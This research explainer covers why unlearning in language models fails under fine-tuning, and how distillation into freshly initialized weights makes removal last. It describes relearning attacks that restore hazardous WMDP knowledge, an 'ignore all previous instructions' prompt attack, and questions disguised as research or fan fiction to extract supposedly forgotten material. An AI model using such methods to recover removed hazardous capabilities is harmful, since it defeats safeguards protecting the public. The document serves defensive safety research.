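# Making unlearning last by distillation, noise and partial reinitialization of a language model's weights

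## Why unlearned models relearn so quickly

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses specified knowledge or a capability while keeping the rest. Cao and Yang introduced the term in 2015, and early work served privacy law. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a person can ask a company to erase their data, a request that is difficult to meet if a model has already trained on the data. For large language models, people also want to remove copyrighted books, toxic language and knowledge useful for building weapons.

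A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, store what it has learned. The clean way to remove something is data filtering, which means taking the unwanted material out of the training data and training again from scratch. For a large model, this is too expensive to repeat on request, and someone first has to find the unwanted material in an enormous corpus. So most unlearning methods instead fine-tune the finished model. This short further round of training moves the weights slightly, and another short round often moves them back.

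The vocabulary here comes from *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025). The *reference model* is the trained model that has both the wanted and the unwanted capabilities. The *forget set* holds examples of the capabilities to remove, and the *retain set* holds examples of the capabilities to keep. The *oracle model* is trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, so it never acquired the unwanted capabilities. An oracle would make unlearning unnecessary, but nobody has one for a commercial model. Researchers can, however, train one for a small experiment and measure other models against it.

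A *relearning attack* fine-tunes an unlearned model, usually on forget data, to see how fast the removed capability returns. Anyone who can download a model's weights can run one. Any network, including the oracle, will learn Korean from enough Korean text, so recovery alone proves little. It is more informative to measure how fast the unlearned model recovers compared with the oracle, and whether it recovers facts that the attack data do not contain. In their small-model experiments, Lee and colleagues repeat each attack at ten learning rates (the learning rate sets the size of each training step) and count the attacker's best result, because a model may resist the attack at one learning rate but not at another.

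### Removing a capability, or deleting a record

Two different goals go by the name of unlearning. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, separate them with a small piece of notation. Let $A(D)$ be the model that a training procedure $A$ produces from a dataset $D$, and let $S$ be the forget set. Deleting records, which they propose to call "untraining", aims at the model

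$$A(D \setminus S),$$

the one that training would have produced without those particular examples. Removing a capability or concept aims at

$$A(D \setminus S^{\text{full}}),$$

where $S^{\text{full}}$ is every example of the concept in the training data and $S$ is only a sample of it. Training involves chance, so each target is really a distribution over models, and the ideal unlearned model is statistically indistinguishable from it.

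In their illustration, a dataset contains many circles and few stars, and the forget set consists of two circles and one star. A model retrained without those three examples still recognizes the two circles, because it learned about circles from the other circles, but it gets the star wrong. This is a perfect result if the goal is to delete those records, but a failure if the goal is to remove the concept "circle or star", since the model should then get every circle wrong as well.

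Whether quick relearning is a problem also depends on the goal of unlearning. It is a problem for a company that claims to have removed knowledge of cyberweapons, but not for one that deleted a customer's records, provided that a model retrained without those records would learn them just as quickly. Most researchers use "unlearning" for both goals, but the common test sets differ in which one they test. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) class the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects, as a test of capability removal. They place TOFU, a collection of question-and-answer pairs about 200 invented authors, closer to record deletion.

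### Three ways to unlearn by fine-tuning

Much of the later work uses models unlearned with three fine-tuning methods. Each method minimizes a loss with one term for the forget set and one for the retain set. These terms are usually based on cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token, averaged over the text. Lower cross-entropy means the model predicts the text better.

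*Gradient Difference* (GradDiff) reverses the sign on the forget data:

$$L = -L_{\text{forget}} + L_{\text{retain}}$$

Minimizing this pushes the model to predict retain text well and forget text badly, with no limit on how badly. Lee and colleagues applied GradDiff to a model of 100 million parameters that had learned both English and Korean, aiming to remove the Korean. After 100 steps, the loss on Korean had risen from 3.47 to between 30.6 and 35.1, depending on the learning rate, while the loss on English went from 4.94 to at most 5.08. A model that assigned equal probability to each of the roughly 256,000 tokens in its vocabulary would have a loss of about 12.5. The unlearned model therefore gave the correct Korean token much less probability than random guessing would.

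*Maximizing Entropy* (MaxEnt) aims for ignorance itself:

$$L = L_{\text{uniform}} + L_{\text{retain}}$$

The first term uses the KL divergence, defined below, to measure how far the model's predictions on forget text are from a uniform distribution. In the same bilingual model, the Korean loss settled at 12.38, very close to the loss from uniform guessing, and the English loss settled at 4.99.

*Representation Misdirection for Unlearning* (RMU) works on the activations inside the network, the vectors of numbers that pass from layer to layer. Write $h(t)$ for the activation at a chosen layer on token $t$, and $h_0(t)$ for its value in the original model. RMU minimizes

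$$L = \sum_{t \,\in\, \text{forget}} \lVert h(t) - c\,u \rVert^2 \; + \sum_{t \,\in\, \text{retain}} \lVert h(t) - h_0(t) \rVert^2,$$

where $u$ is a random direction and $c$ a scale. On forget text the later layers receive a vector that has nothing to do with the text, and on retain text they receive roughly what they always did. RMU did poorly on the bilingual model. Even the gentlest learning rate raised the English loss to 5.46 and the Korean loss only to 7.27.

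### What a little fine-tuning brings back

These methods can work very well when judged by the model's outputs. But they may only *suppress* a capability, so that the model stops showing it while the weights still allow its quick recovery.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, tested whether fine-tuning teaches an unlearned model the facts again or recovers facts still in its weights. They used RMU to unlearn the cybersecurity questions of WMDP from Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model. Accuracy fell from 57.6% to 28.7%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. They then fine-tuned the model on 80% of the unlearned facts and tested it on the other 20%, splitting the facts so that the two parts shared as little information as possible. Accuracy on the 20% rose to 54.6%, recovering about nine tenths of what the model had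 lost. The fine-tuning data could hardly have taught the model those answers, so they must have survived in the weights.

The recovery under fine-tuning cannot be mainly a repair of general damage to the model. RMU did cause such damage, lowering accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, from 65.1% to 52.8%. But a gentler method in the same experiment, which pushes the outputs of certain layers away from their original direction, lowered MMLU accuracy by only 3.3 points, and the cybersecurity score still rose from 27.3% after unlearning to 55.8% after the attack.

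Recovery can also take very little training. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) trained unlearned copies of the model Yi-6B for a single pass over the forget set. For two of their six unlearning methods, one of them closely related to GradDiff, accuracy on that set returned to about 77%, compared with 78.9% before unlearning. This is the easier attack because it trains on the same material it tests, and the unlearning had only partly lowered accuracy to begin with.

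The attacker may not need the forget data. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) made a model forget the full names of some of TOFU's invented authors, then fine-tuned it on two kinds of harmless questions. Questions about the same authors that did not ask for names had little effect, but questions that asked for other authors' names in the same wording restored the forgotten names after a small number of updates. On a benchmark of Harry Potter trivia, fine-tuning on "Lorem ipsum" filler restored about as much knowledge as fine-tuning on passages about the books. By contrast, *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), which tests models unlearned by steering their representations, reports that a few forget-related samples restore the knowledge fully and unrelated samples do not. The results may be compatible, because "unrelated" usually refers to topic, and Yoon and colleagues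 argue that sentence form matters more. It is still unsettled how far harmless fine-tuning undoes unlearning in general.

Training an unlearned model on some of the forgotten facts can bring back others. Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, suggest that this happens because unlearning adds a single shared "inhibitor", a mechanism that blocks all the forgotten material, so removing it for one part removes it for the rest. They show the effect in a toy classifier that sorts points on a plane. After the classifier unlearned two groups of points, A and B, its accuracy on A was 0.02. Relearning B alone raised its accuracy on A to 0.93.

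Xiao and colleagues give a more geometrical account. A model's activations vary a great deal along a few directions and only slightly along the many others. In their measurements, unlearning mostly shifted the activations along the few dominant directions, and relearning undid those shifts, often by more than 90%. A simplified analysis of the training dynamics gives the share recovered along direction $k$ after $T$ steps as roughly

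$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T},$$

with $\sigma_k^2$ the variance along that direction and $c$ a constant. When a dominant direction has recovered 95%, a direction with a hundredth of its variance has recovered 3%.

Guided by that analysis, the same researchers steered the unlearning towards the minor directions and filtered its updates. This held the cybersecurity score after the attack to 31.6%, with almost no loss on MMLU, so fine-tuning can sometimes resist this attack. Still, there is reason to suspect that the old weights themselves speed up relearning, since Lee and colleagues found that a reference model relearned quickly even after they had trained it to copy an oracle's outputs almost perfectly.

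### Distillation and fresh weights

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Developers use it routinely to make small, cheap models from large ones. Ordinary training offers only the one token that came next in the text, whereas distillation offers the teacher's full set of probabilities over the vocabulary. The usual measure of the mismatch is the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a given context $x$, with teacher probabilities $p$ and student probabilities $q$, it is

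$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q) = \sum_{v} p(v \mid x)\,\ln\frac{p(v \mid x)}{q(v \mid x)},$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. Training averages this over many contexts and adjusts only the student.

Take a vocabulary of three words, *tea*, *soup* and *gravel*, and the context "She drank the". Suppose the teacher gives them probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and an untrained student gives each a third. Then

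$$\mathrm{KL} = 0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.333} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.333} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.333} \approx 0.519 - 0.102 - 0.120 = 0.297.$$

Individual terms can be negative, but the total never is, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. If training brings the student to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the divergence falls to 0.027. The divergence penalizes some errors more than others. A student at 0.79, 0.20 and 0.01 looks about as close, but its divergence is 0.146 because it assigns a probability of only 0.01 to a word to which the teacher assigns 0.1.

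When a teacher unlearned with MaxEnt is given forget text, it assigns each of the three words a probability of one third. The untrained student already does the same, so the divergence is zero and the student learns nothing from that context. A real teacher's output is never perfectly uniform, so a little of the unlearned knowledge may still reach the student, but the example illustrates how distillation could pass on the teacher's behavior without the knowledge that remains in its weights but doesn't show in its output.

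That depends on the student starting empty, which is where random initialization comes in. Before any training a network needs starting weights, and the standard practice is to draw them at random, on a scale that keeps signals from growing or dying out as they pass through the layers. A common recipe, Xavier initialization, draws each weight of a layer with $n_{\text{in}}$ inputs and $n_{\text{out}}$ outputs uniformly between $-a$ and $a$, where

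$$a = \sqrt{\frac{6}{n_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}}}}.$$

For a layer with 320 inputs and 1,280 outputs, as in the small bilingual model, $a$ is about 0.06. Weights drawn this way contain no information from any training data. Reinitialization replaces trained weights with such values in all or part of the network.

If the old weights hold the knowledge, one can replace or damage them and rebuild only the wanted capabilities. The most thorough version distills an unlearned model into a randomly initialized student. Versions that need less compute shrink the old weights and add noise before distilling. Others reset a few layers, or only the weights most closely tied to the forget data, and then retrain. Every version also damages capabilities worth keeping, and restoring them takes compute.

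## Copying a clean model's outputs into the original weights

GradDiff and MaxEnt, like many unlearning methods, adjust a model's weights until its outputs look right. At best, such a method produces a model whose outputs match those of the oracle, which never saw the unwanted data. Lee and colleagues tested whether even that would make unlearning last. They trained an oracle, distilled its outputs into the reference model, and measured how quickly the unwanted capability returned.

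### Two test beds

They ran the experiment in two settings that they reused in much of their later work. The models are scaled-down versions of Gemma 2, Google's family of openly available language models.

| | Language | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| To keep | English web documents | Addition and subtraction |
| To forget | Korean web documents | Multiplication and division |
| Parameters | 100 million | 300 million |
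| Training of the reference model | 1 billion tokens of English and 1 billion of Korean | About 100 million tokens: all four operations, mixed with English text |
| Training of the oracle | 1 billion tokens of English | About 100 million tokens, with more English text in place of multiplication and division |
| Measure | Cross-entropy on 500,000 unseen tokens of each language | Accuracy on unseen problems |

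For the arithmetic setting, Lee and colleagues generated a million problems. Some are bare equations, such as "36 / 9 = 4", and others are short word problems about sharing cookies or adding marbles. Addition and subtraction use whole numbers up to 50, while multiplication and division mostly use smaller ones. No division leaves a remainder. Before any unlearning, the reference model solved 87.5% of the addition and subtraction problems and 86.8% of the multiplication and division problems.

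Both settings are simpler than a real removal task. Korean makes up half of the bilingual model's training text and looks nothing like English, whereas knowledge of cyberweapons would be a tiny part of a large corpus and closely tied to ordinary programming. The models are also weak. The reference model's loss of 4.94 on English means that it typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 0.7%. The arithmetic oracle is not perfectly clean, since ordinary English web text presumably contains some multiplication.

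### Same outputs, different speeds of relearning

In each setting, the oracle teaches two students. One starts from the reference model's weights, which encode what that model learned about Korean or multiplication, and the other starts from random weights. Both train on the same mixture of wanted and unwanted text to minimize the forward KL divergence from the oracle. The oracle never learned Korean, so it predicts Korean text badly, and the students learn to make the same bad predictions.

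This distillation involves much heavier training than ordinary unlearning. GradDiff ran for 100 steps on the bilingual model, while each bilingual student here made a full pass over the pretraining data. Each arithmetic student trained for 1,000 steps, as many as in pretraining. The peak learning rates were at least as high as in pretraining. By the end, both students' divergence from the oracle was close to zero.

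Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned the oracle and both students on forget data for 500 steps. The language setting used about 8 million tokens of Korean, less than 1% of what the reference model was originally trained on. The arithmetic setting used about 2 million tokens of multiplication and division mixed with English text. The ten learning rates ranged from 0.000001 to 0.001. They tested the models every five steps and counted the attacker's best result at each test.

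In both settings, the student that started from the reference model relearned the forgotten capability much faster than the oracle. The student that started from random weights relearned at close to the oracle's speed. This held at every learning rate, not only for the best attacker.

Two models can give nearly the same outputs and still respond very differently to the same fine-tuning, so a good score on an output test is weak evidence that a capability is gone. The problem can only be worse for practical methods, whose targets only approximate an oracle's outputs. Lee and colleagues conclude that training on outputs is "likely insufficient" for robust unlearning.

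A toy model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows how this can happen. Let its output for an input $x$ be $abx$, and let training have set $a = 1$ and $b = 5$, so that the model multiplies by 5. Now "unlearn" this by setting $a$ to 0. The output is then zero for every $x$. A fresh model with $a = 0$ and $b = 0.1$ also outputs zero for every $x$, so no test of outputs can tell the two apart. Fine-tune both on the single example $x = 1$, $y = 5$, with the squared error $L = \tfrac{1}{2}(abx - y)^2$. The gradients are

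$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = (abx - y)\,bx, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = (abx - y)\,ax.$$

Because $a$ is 0, the gradient for $b$ is zero and only $a$ changes. At a learning rate of 0.04, the unlearned model's $a$ goes from 0 to $0.04 \times 5 \times 5 = 1$, so after one step the model multiplies its input by 5 again. In the fresh model, $a$ goes to $0.04 \times 5 \times 0.1 = 0.02$, and the output for $x = 1$ is 0.002. The unlearned model still has the old capability in $b$, and the zero in $a$ only blocks it, much like the "inhibitor" that Qian and colleagues propose.

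Lee and colleagues' experiment does not establish that this happens inside a language model, because it measures how fast Korean comes back and does not locate any Korean in the weights. The student that started from the reference model may have kept Korean vocabulary and grammar almost intact but been prevented from using them, or it may have kept only more general features that make any new language easier to learn. Fine-tuning all the models on a language that none of them had seen could separate these explanations, but Lee and colleagues tested relearning only on the forgotten capability.

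The student that started from random weights relearned slowly, even though it processed the same Korean text during distillation and trained on about twice as much text as the English-only oracle. So neither exposure to Korean text nor the amount of training seems to explain the gap. The outputs may still not have been quite the same. A student's predictions could contain small traces of Korean even when the average divergence is close to zero, and a finer test might have found them.

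### Teachers made from the model itself

Developers of real models have no oracle to copy. Lee and colleagues went on to use ordinary unlearned models as teachers for randomly initialized students. Other researchers start from the original weights and use a form of *self-distillation*, in which they alter the model's outputs on the forget set and then train the same model to reproduce the altered outputs. In the oracle experiment's terms, the student starts from the reference model and has a less ideal teacher.

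The alteration usually acts on the logits, the raw scores that a model computes for every token in its vocabulary before converting them into probabilities. Dong, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *UNDIAL*, subtract a constant $\gamma$ from the logit of the token that actually comes next in the text to be forgotten. If the model originally gave that token probability $p$, its probability in the new target is

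$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{-\gamma}}{1 - p + p\,e^{-\gamma}},$$

and all the other tokens grow in proportion. Suppose a model gives a memorized token a probability of 0.90, the runner-up 0.06 and everything else 0.04. With $\gamma = 3$, the target becomes 0.31, 0.41 and 0.28, so the runner-up is now the most likely token. With $\gamma = 10$, the memorized token falls to 0.0004. The model then trains towards these fixed probabilities at every position in the text. Gradient ascent, which simply raises the loss on forget text, has no natural stopping point and often wrecks the model. UNDIAL's target gives training somewhere to settle.

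Dong and colleagues tried this on the 125-million-parameter version of GPT-Neo, an older open model. The forget set came from 15,000 passages that models of this family can reproduce from memory. They scored how much the model's continuation of a passage overlapped with the real one. The score fell from 0.202 to 0.111 with $\gamma = 3$ and to 0.019 with $\gamma = 10$. Average accuracy on six language benchmarks hardly changed, but MAUVE, a measure of how closely generated text resembles human writing, fell from 0.718 to 0.674 with $\gamma = 3$ and to 0.450 with $\gamma = 10$.

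Much of a memorized sentence is ordinary language. In "Rajeev Majumdar's birth date is June 9, 1951", only the name and the date are worth forgetting. *SHRED* (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026) therefore alters only some positions. It runs the model over the text, ranks the positions by the probability the model gave to the actual token, and selects the half with the lowest probabilities, where names, dates and other specific facts tend to be. At each selected position, it sets the actual token's logit to minus infinity, so the token's probability in the target is exactly zero. This is the limit of UNDIAL's formula as $\gamma$ grows. When the model should also forget paraphrases of the text, *SHRED* zeroes out the other likely tokens at that position too.

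At the remaining positions, the target is the model's original prediction, so ordinary language in the forget set serves as a retain set. On TOFU, a test set about invented authors, altering the targets at half to three quarters of positions gave a better trade-off between forgetting and general ability than altering them all, which is close to what UNDIAL does.

Zhong, Yang and Zhu (2026), in *DUET*, do not edit the probabilities by hand. Their teacher is the same model with an instruction in front of each question, for example to answer as if it had never known the Harry Potter books. The student receives the question without the instruction and trains to produce the teacher's logits. With $x$ for the question, $c$ for the instruction and $g_i$ for the logit of token $i$, the loss is

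$$\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top } K} \ell\big(g_i^{\text{student}}(x),\; g_i^{\text{teacher}}(c + x)\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the Huber loss, which grows with the square of small differences and only linearly with large ones. The sum covers the 1,000 tokens to which the teacher gives the highest logits, and only at the first position of the answer. Questions on other subjects go through the same loss. The instruction makes little difference to the teacher's answers there, so the student learns to leave them as they were.

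DUET's training set has only 100 questions about Harry Potter and 100 about other things, about 2,200 tokens in all. On 500 Harry Potter questions, DUET lowered the overlap between the correct answers and those of Llama-3.2-3B, an openly available model, from 40.0 to 6.0 on a scale of 100. The model's accuracy on MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, stayed at 61.5%, but its overlap score on other general questions fell from 84.3 to 78.3. In another model, Zephyr-7B, DUET lowered accuracy on the biology questions of WMDP, the hazardous-knowledge test, from 63.7% to 29.4%.

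Changing the first token is enough. When Zhong and colleagues trained on whole answers at the same learning rate, the model forgot no more, and its MMLU accuracy fell by more than five points. They suggest that the first token largely determines the rest of the answer. A change that works mainly by steering the opening of an answer looks more like suppression than removal. However, the forgetting carried over to a task where the model continued a passage about Harry Potter instead of answering a question, with the overlap falling from 26.5 to 7.1.

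DUET's teacher still contains the knowledge missing from its outputs. The oracle had no knowledge of Korean, but even a student trained to copy its outputs relearned Korean faster than the oracle did.

### Prompt attacks are not relearning attacks

A prompt attack searches for an input that makes the model reveal the unlearned knowledge. Unlike a relearning attack, it does not change the weights. A model may withstand every prompt an attacker tries and still recover the knowledge after a little fine-tuning, so resistance to prompt attacks is weak evidence that unlearning will last.

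Zhong and colleagues tested DUET only against prompt attacks. Their first attack was a prompt to ignore all previous instructions. It worked almost completely against the teacher, whose unlearning consists of an instruction, and raised the overlap with the correct Harry Potter answers from 4.5 to 37.6. For the DUET student, the overlap rose only from 6.0 to 7.3. This shows that the training moved the teacher's behavior into the weights, but the attack was unlikely to have much effect on the student because it has no instruction to ignore. Zhong and colleagues call the teacher's failure a "relearning vulnerability", although the attack involves no training.

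Their other attack disguises the questions as academic research or as help with fan fiction. They put each disguised question to the model ten times and had another language model judge whether the output revealed the answer. About 36% of the attempts on DUET succeeded, compared with 38% to 44% for three methods that fine-tune on the forget data. Rewording a question can therefore still recover a good deal of the supposedly forgotten material, without any change to the weights. A model that reveals this much when prompted would probably relearn the material quickly if fine-tuned on Harry Potter, but Zhong and colleagues did not test this.

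Dong and colleagues use "robust" in the title of the UNDIAL paper to describe the stability they set out to show under different training settings, larger forget sets and repeated unlearning requests. Their extraction test also examines outputs, by giving the model the beginning of a memorized passage and checking the continuation. Lee and colleagues later tested UNDIAL against relearning attacks on both of their test beds, as one of the methods they compared with UNDO.

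UNDIAL can also fall short even without an attack. In Zhong and colleagues' comparison on Harry Potter, it lowered the overlap on the 500 questions only from 40.0 to 29.1. They had their own method to promote, and they point out that UNDIAL was designed for a different goal, which was to stop models from reproducing memorized text. Still, the result fits how UNDIAL works, since a model that is unlikely to recite a passage may still answer questions about its contents.

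Hu and colleagues, who developed SHRED, tested how well it resists relearning. They used it to unlearn 400 question-and-answer pairs from TOFU, then fine-tuned the model on 40 of the pairs for 200 steps. They also fine-tuned an oracle, a model trained without the 400 pairs, to measure how much a model learns from the 40 examples alone. The average probability given to the correct answers rose by 0.05 for the oracle and 0.15 for SHRED, compared with 0.47 for negative preference optimization, a gentler relative of gradient ascent, and 0.67 for RMU.

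SHRED's score rose three times as much as the oracle's but far less than the other methods' scores, and SHRED had started from the model's original weights. This does not contradict the oracle-matching experiment, because the attack was much lighter. It used 40 short examples, where Lee and colleagues used millions of tokens, and Hu and colleagues describe no search for the attacker's best learning rate. TOFU's invented facts may well also be easier to remove without a trace, because they entered the model through a short round of fine-tuning just before the unlearning, whereas Korean made up half of the bilingual model's training data.

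Hu and colleagues also ran a *membership inference attack*, which uses a model's outputs to infer whether a given passage was in its training data. On a benchmark of news articles, a score of 0 means the forgotten passages are as hard to detect as they are in a retrained model, and −100 means they are fully exposed. SHRED moved the score from −99.8 to −12.2, but the model's score on knowledge it should have kept fell from 0.552 to 0.389. The attack result matters for privacy, but the attack, like a prompt attack, involves no training.

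One of their sample answers suggests some caution about such scores. Asked for the birth date of Rajeev Majumdar, one of TOFU's invented authors, the original model correctly answered June 9, 1951. The retrained model made up August 12, 1971, and the model unlearned with SHRED gave March 25, 1951. Hu and colleagues count this last answer as forgotten, but the year is correct, which may be a coincidence.

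SHRED is also poorly suited to removing a whole capability, because it can only demote tokens that occur in the forget set. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, it lowered accuracy by just 3 to 5 points unless Hu and colleagues used settings that ruined the model's general knowledge. They attribute this to the texts that WMDP supplies for unlearning, which cover few of the correct answers. By a generous count, only 46% of the answers share keywords with the texts, and after reading five of the matches, they estimate the true coverage at 10% to 15%. They conclude that WMDP is outside SHRED's intended scope. SHRED's good result under relearning therefore applies to a list of specific facts, and nobody knows whether it would carry over to a whole capability such as the Korean in Lee and colleagues' model.

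## Distilling an unlearned model into a freshly initialized one

In the oracle experiment, a student with random starting weights relearned Korean about as slowly as the oracle that taught it. Developers have no oracle, but with little compute they can make an unlearned model whose outputs resemble an oracle's. Lee and colleagues use such a model as the teacher in a method they call Unlearn-and-Distill.

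### Unlearning first, then a full training run

The first stage is ordinary unlearning by fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues applied GradDiff, MaxEnt and RMU separately to the bilingual model and the arithmetic model. They ran GradDiff and MaxEnt for 100 steps on the bilingual model and 10 on the arithmetic model, and RMU for 500 steps on each. For each method, they tried eight learning rates and kept the run that best balanced forgetting with retained ability.

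In the second stage, a new network of the same architecture started from random weights and was trained to minimize the forward KL divergence from the unlearned model. The training text was the reference model's pretraining data, with the Korean or the multiplication still in it. This text doesn't have to be sorted into material to forget and material to retain, because the unlearned model already handles the two differently in its predictions.

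Only the first stage needs examples labeled as forget or retain data. Lee and colleagues put the labeled share at less than 0.01% of the pretraining data. Their settings for the bilingual model (100 steps, four documents a step, up to 2,048 tokens each) would allow about 800,000 tokens of Korean, which is closer to 0.04% of the two billion tokens, though either share is tiny.

Nearly all the compute goes into the second stage. The student receives as many updates as the reference model did in pretraining, and the teacher also has to process every batch to supply the targets. By a common rule of thumb, training a model with $P$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes about $6PD$ arithmetic operations, of which $2PD$ go into computing the outputs. A teacher of the same size adds another $2PD$:

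$$6PD + 2PD = 8PD.$$

That is a third more than ordinary training on the same text. In an online discussion of the method, one reader had expected distillation to take about a tenth as much compute as pretraining, and the developers said the result had surprised them too. One of their guesses was that they had trained the reference models too briefly, which made pretraining seem to need less compute.

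The method adds much less compute for a company that already plans to distill its model, since only the short unlearning stage is new. But companies usually distill into a smaller model, and in these experiments the student was always the same size as the teacher.

### How quickly the students relearned

Lee and colleagues ran the 500-step attack from the oracle experiment on each unlearned model, its distilled student and the oracle. The student relearned more slowly than its teacher with all three unlearning methods and in both settings, and in some cases its relearning curve was close to the oracle's. The student's advantage held for both the attacker's best result and the average over learning rates. The weakest student, distilled from an RMU teacher in the arithmetic setting, still resisted the attack clearly better than its teacher but fell well short of the oracle.

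According to the developers, even the arithmetic oracle reached about 50% under the strongest attack. A perfect student would presumably reach the same level. Distillation helps because the attacker has to reteach most of the capability, using data that contain it.

Another possible explanation for the slow relearning is that the student spends a whole training run learning to give uninformative answers to Korean text, and this habit hinders the attacker. The developers mention a preliminary experiment that counts against this. They removed the Korean text from the distillation data, so the student never practiced such answers, and report that the approach still worked in the bilingual setting. They give no figures, but the result fits the view that relearning is slow mainly because the student starts from fresh weights.

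### A poor teacher

The three methods produced teachers of differing quality. The table gives cross-entropy loss for the bilingual model and accuracy for the arithmetic model. Ranges cover all eight learning rates, and the arithmetic figures for GradDiff come from the run with the widest gap between the two accuracies.

| | English loss | Korean loss | Addition and subtraction | Multiplication and division |
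|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 4.94 | 3.47 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| MaxEnt | 4.99 | 12.38 | 79.5% | 1.3% |
| GradDiff | 4.99 to 5.08 | 30.6 to 35.1 | 81.5% | 1.5% |
| RMU | 5.46 to 9.85 | 7.27 to 11.28 | 61.5% | 6.8% |

In arithmetic, the RMU teacher lost far more of the wanted skill than the MaxEnt teacher and kept more of the unwanted one. Lee and colleagues suggest that this explains why the RMU teacher's student was weaker. A teacher that can still solve some multiplication problems passes on some of that ability, because distillation trains the student to copy the teacher's outputs.

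Accuracy can also understate how much a student can learn from a teacher, because it counts only the top answer. Suppose a teacher gives 41 a probability of 0.25 and 42 a probability of 0.20 for "6 * 7 =". The teacher's top answer is wrong, but a student that copies these probabilities learns that 42 is a likely answer. Over a whole training run, the student could learn a fair amount of the multiplication table from many such examples.

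GradDiff raises a different worry because it pushes the probability of the correct Korean token far below chance. A model that reliably avoided the right token would have to contain information about which token was right, and a student might learn this from what the teacher avoids. The forward KL divergence probably limits this leakage, because it weights each token's term by the teacher's probability for that token. Tokens with almost no probability under the teacher therefore have little influence on the student. The bilingual GradDiff teacher may also favor the same few wrong tokens everywhere, which would reveal nothing about Korean.

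The evidence that worse teachers produce worse students is weak. It comes mainly from comparing unlearning methods that differ in more than teacher quality. RMU also produced the worst teacher in the bilingual setting, yet Lee and colleagues call only the arithmetic student disappointing. A cleaner test would distill several MaxEnt teachers of different strength. The learning-rate search had already produced some, including an arithmetic model that kept 86% of the wanted skill and 12.8% of the unwanted one, but Lee and colleagues distilled only the run they had selected.

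The search matters in practice because a small change in learning rate can decide whether unlearning works. With GradDiff on arithmetic, a learning rate of 0.000007 left accuracy on multiplication and division at 83.3%, while a rate of 0.000008 reduced it to 1.5%. Each attempt takes only ten steps, so a developer can try many teachers before distilling one of them.

### What harmless text can reveal

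A teacher can also pass on knowledge through text that has nothing to do with the forget set. Addie Foote, one of the developers, gave an example in the same discussion. Suppose a developer wants a model to forget that a company has a data center in location Y. They remove every sentence that mentions it, but keep one about the company's other data center, in location Z. A model trained on that sentence in the ordinary way learns only about Z. But a student is trained to match the teacher's probabilities. Where the sentence names the location, a teacher that has learned about both sites might give Z a probability of 0.5 and Y a probability of 0.4, so the student learns about both.

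The teacher in the example has not unlearned anything. Unlearning should lower the probability of Y, but unlearning methods train on a forget set, which does not include the harmless sentence. If the method changes the model's predictions only on text that resembles the forget set, Y may keep some of its probability here.

The developers saw something like this with TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic children's stories. They made a small model unlearn the ability to tell stories involving trees, then distilled it into another small model. This student was vulnerable to relearning. In a separate preliminary test, they instead removed the forget data from the distillation text, and the student still did well on the forget data without any attack. Foote's explanation is that stories with and without trees provide very similar contexts, so the teacher's predictions on stories without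 trees were enough to teach the student about trees. Korean seldom follows English text, which may be why the same approach worked in the bilingual setting. Both TinyStories tests were informal, and there are no published figures for them. They still matter because hazardous biology shares far more contexts with ordinary biology than Korean does with English.

In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) used a controlled experiment to show that a student can learn facts from a teacher's probabilities even when those facts are missing from the student's training examples. They trained a small transformer, the teacher, on 3,830 of the 12,769 possible sums in arithmetic where totals wrap around at 113, as hours do at 12. They stopped training when the teacher had memorized its sums but had not found the general rule. They then trained students on the teacher's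 probabilities for some of the 3,830 sums and tested them on the rest. When trained on enough sums, the students answered all the rest correctly. They did no better than the teacher on sums it had never seen, so they had recovered its memorized answers rather than worked out the rule.

How much leaks depends on the *temperature*, a number $\tau$ that divides the logits:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}.$$

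If three tokens have logits 5, 2 and 0, their probabilities at $\tau = 1$ are about 0.95, 0.05 and 0.006. At $\tau = 10$ they are 0.43, 0.32 and 0.26, so the student's training targets show much more clearly how the teacher ranks the less likely tokens. At $\tau = 0.1$ the first token gets nearly all the probability. Behrens and Zdeborová found strong leakage at $\tau = 10$, but at $\tau = 0.1$ the student's performance no longer depended on which teacher it had.

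They did not test unlearned teachers, so any lesson for unlearning is an inference. Lee and colleagues used a temperature of 1 and suspected that a different one might make distillation faster. A developer who raises the temperature to speed up distillation may also transfer more of the teacher's leftover knowledge to the student.

### Subliminal learning

Some traits pass from teacher to student through data that seem unrelated to them. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their set-up. In one example, they instructed a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tuned a student model on the numbers alone, and it sometimes showed a preference for cats too.

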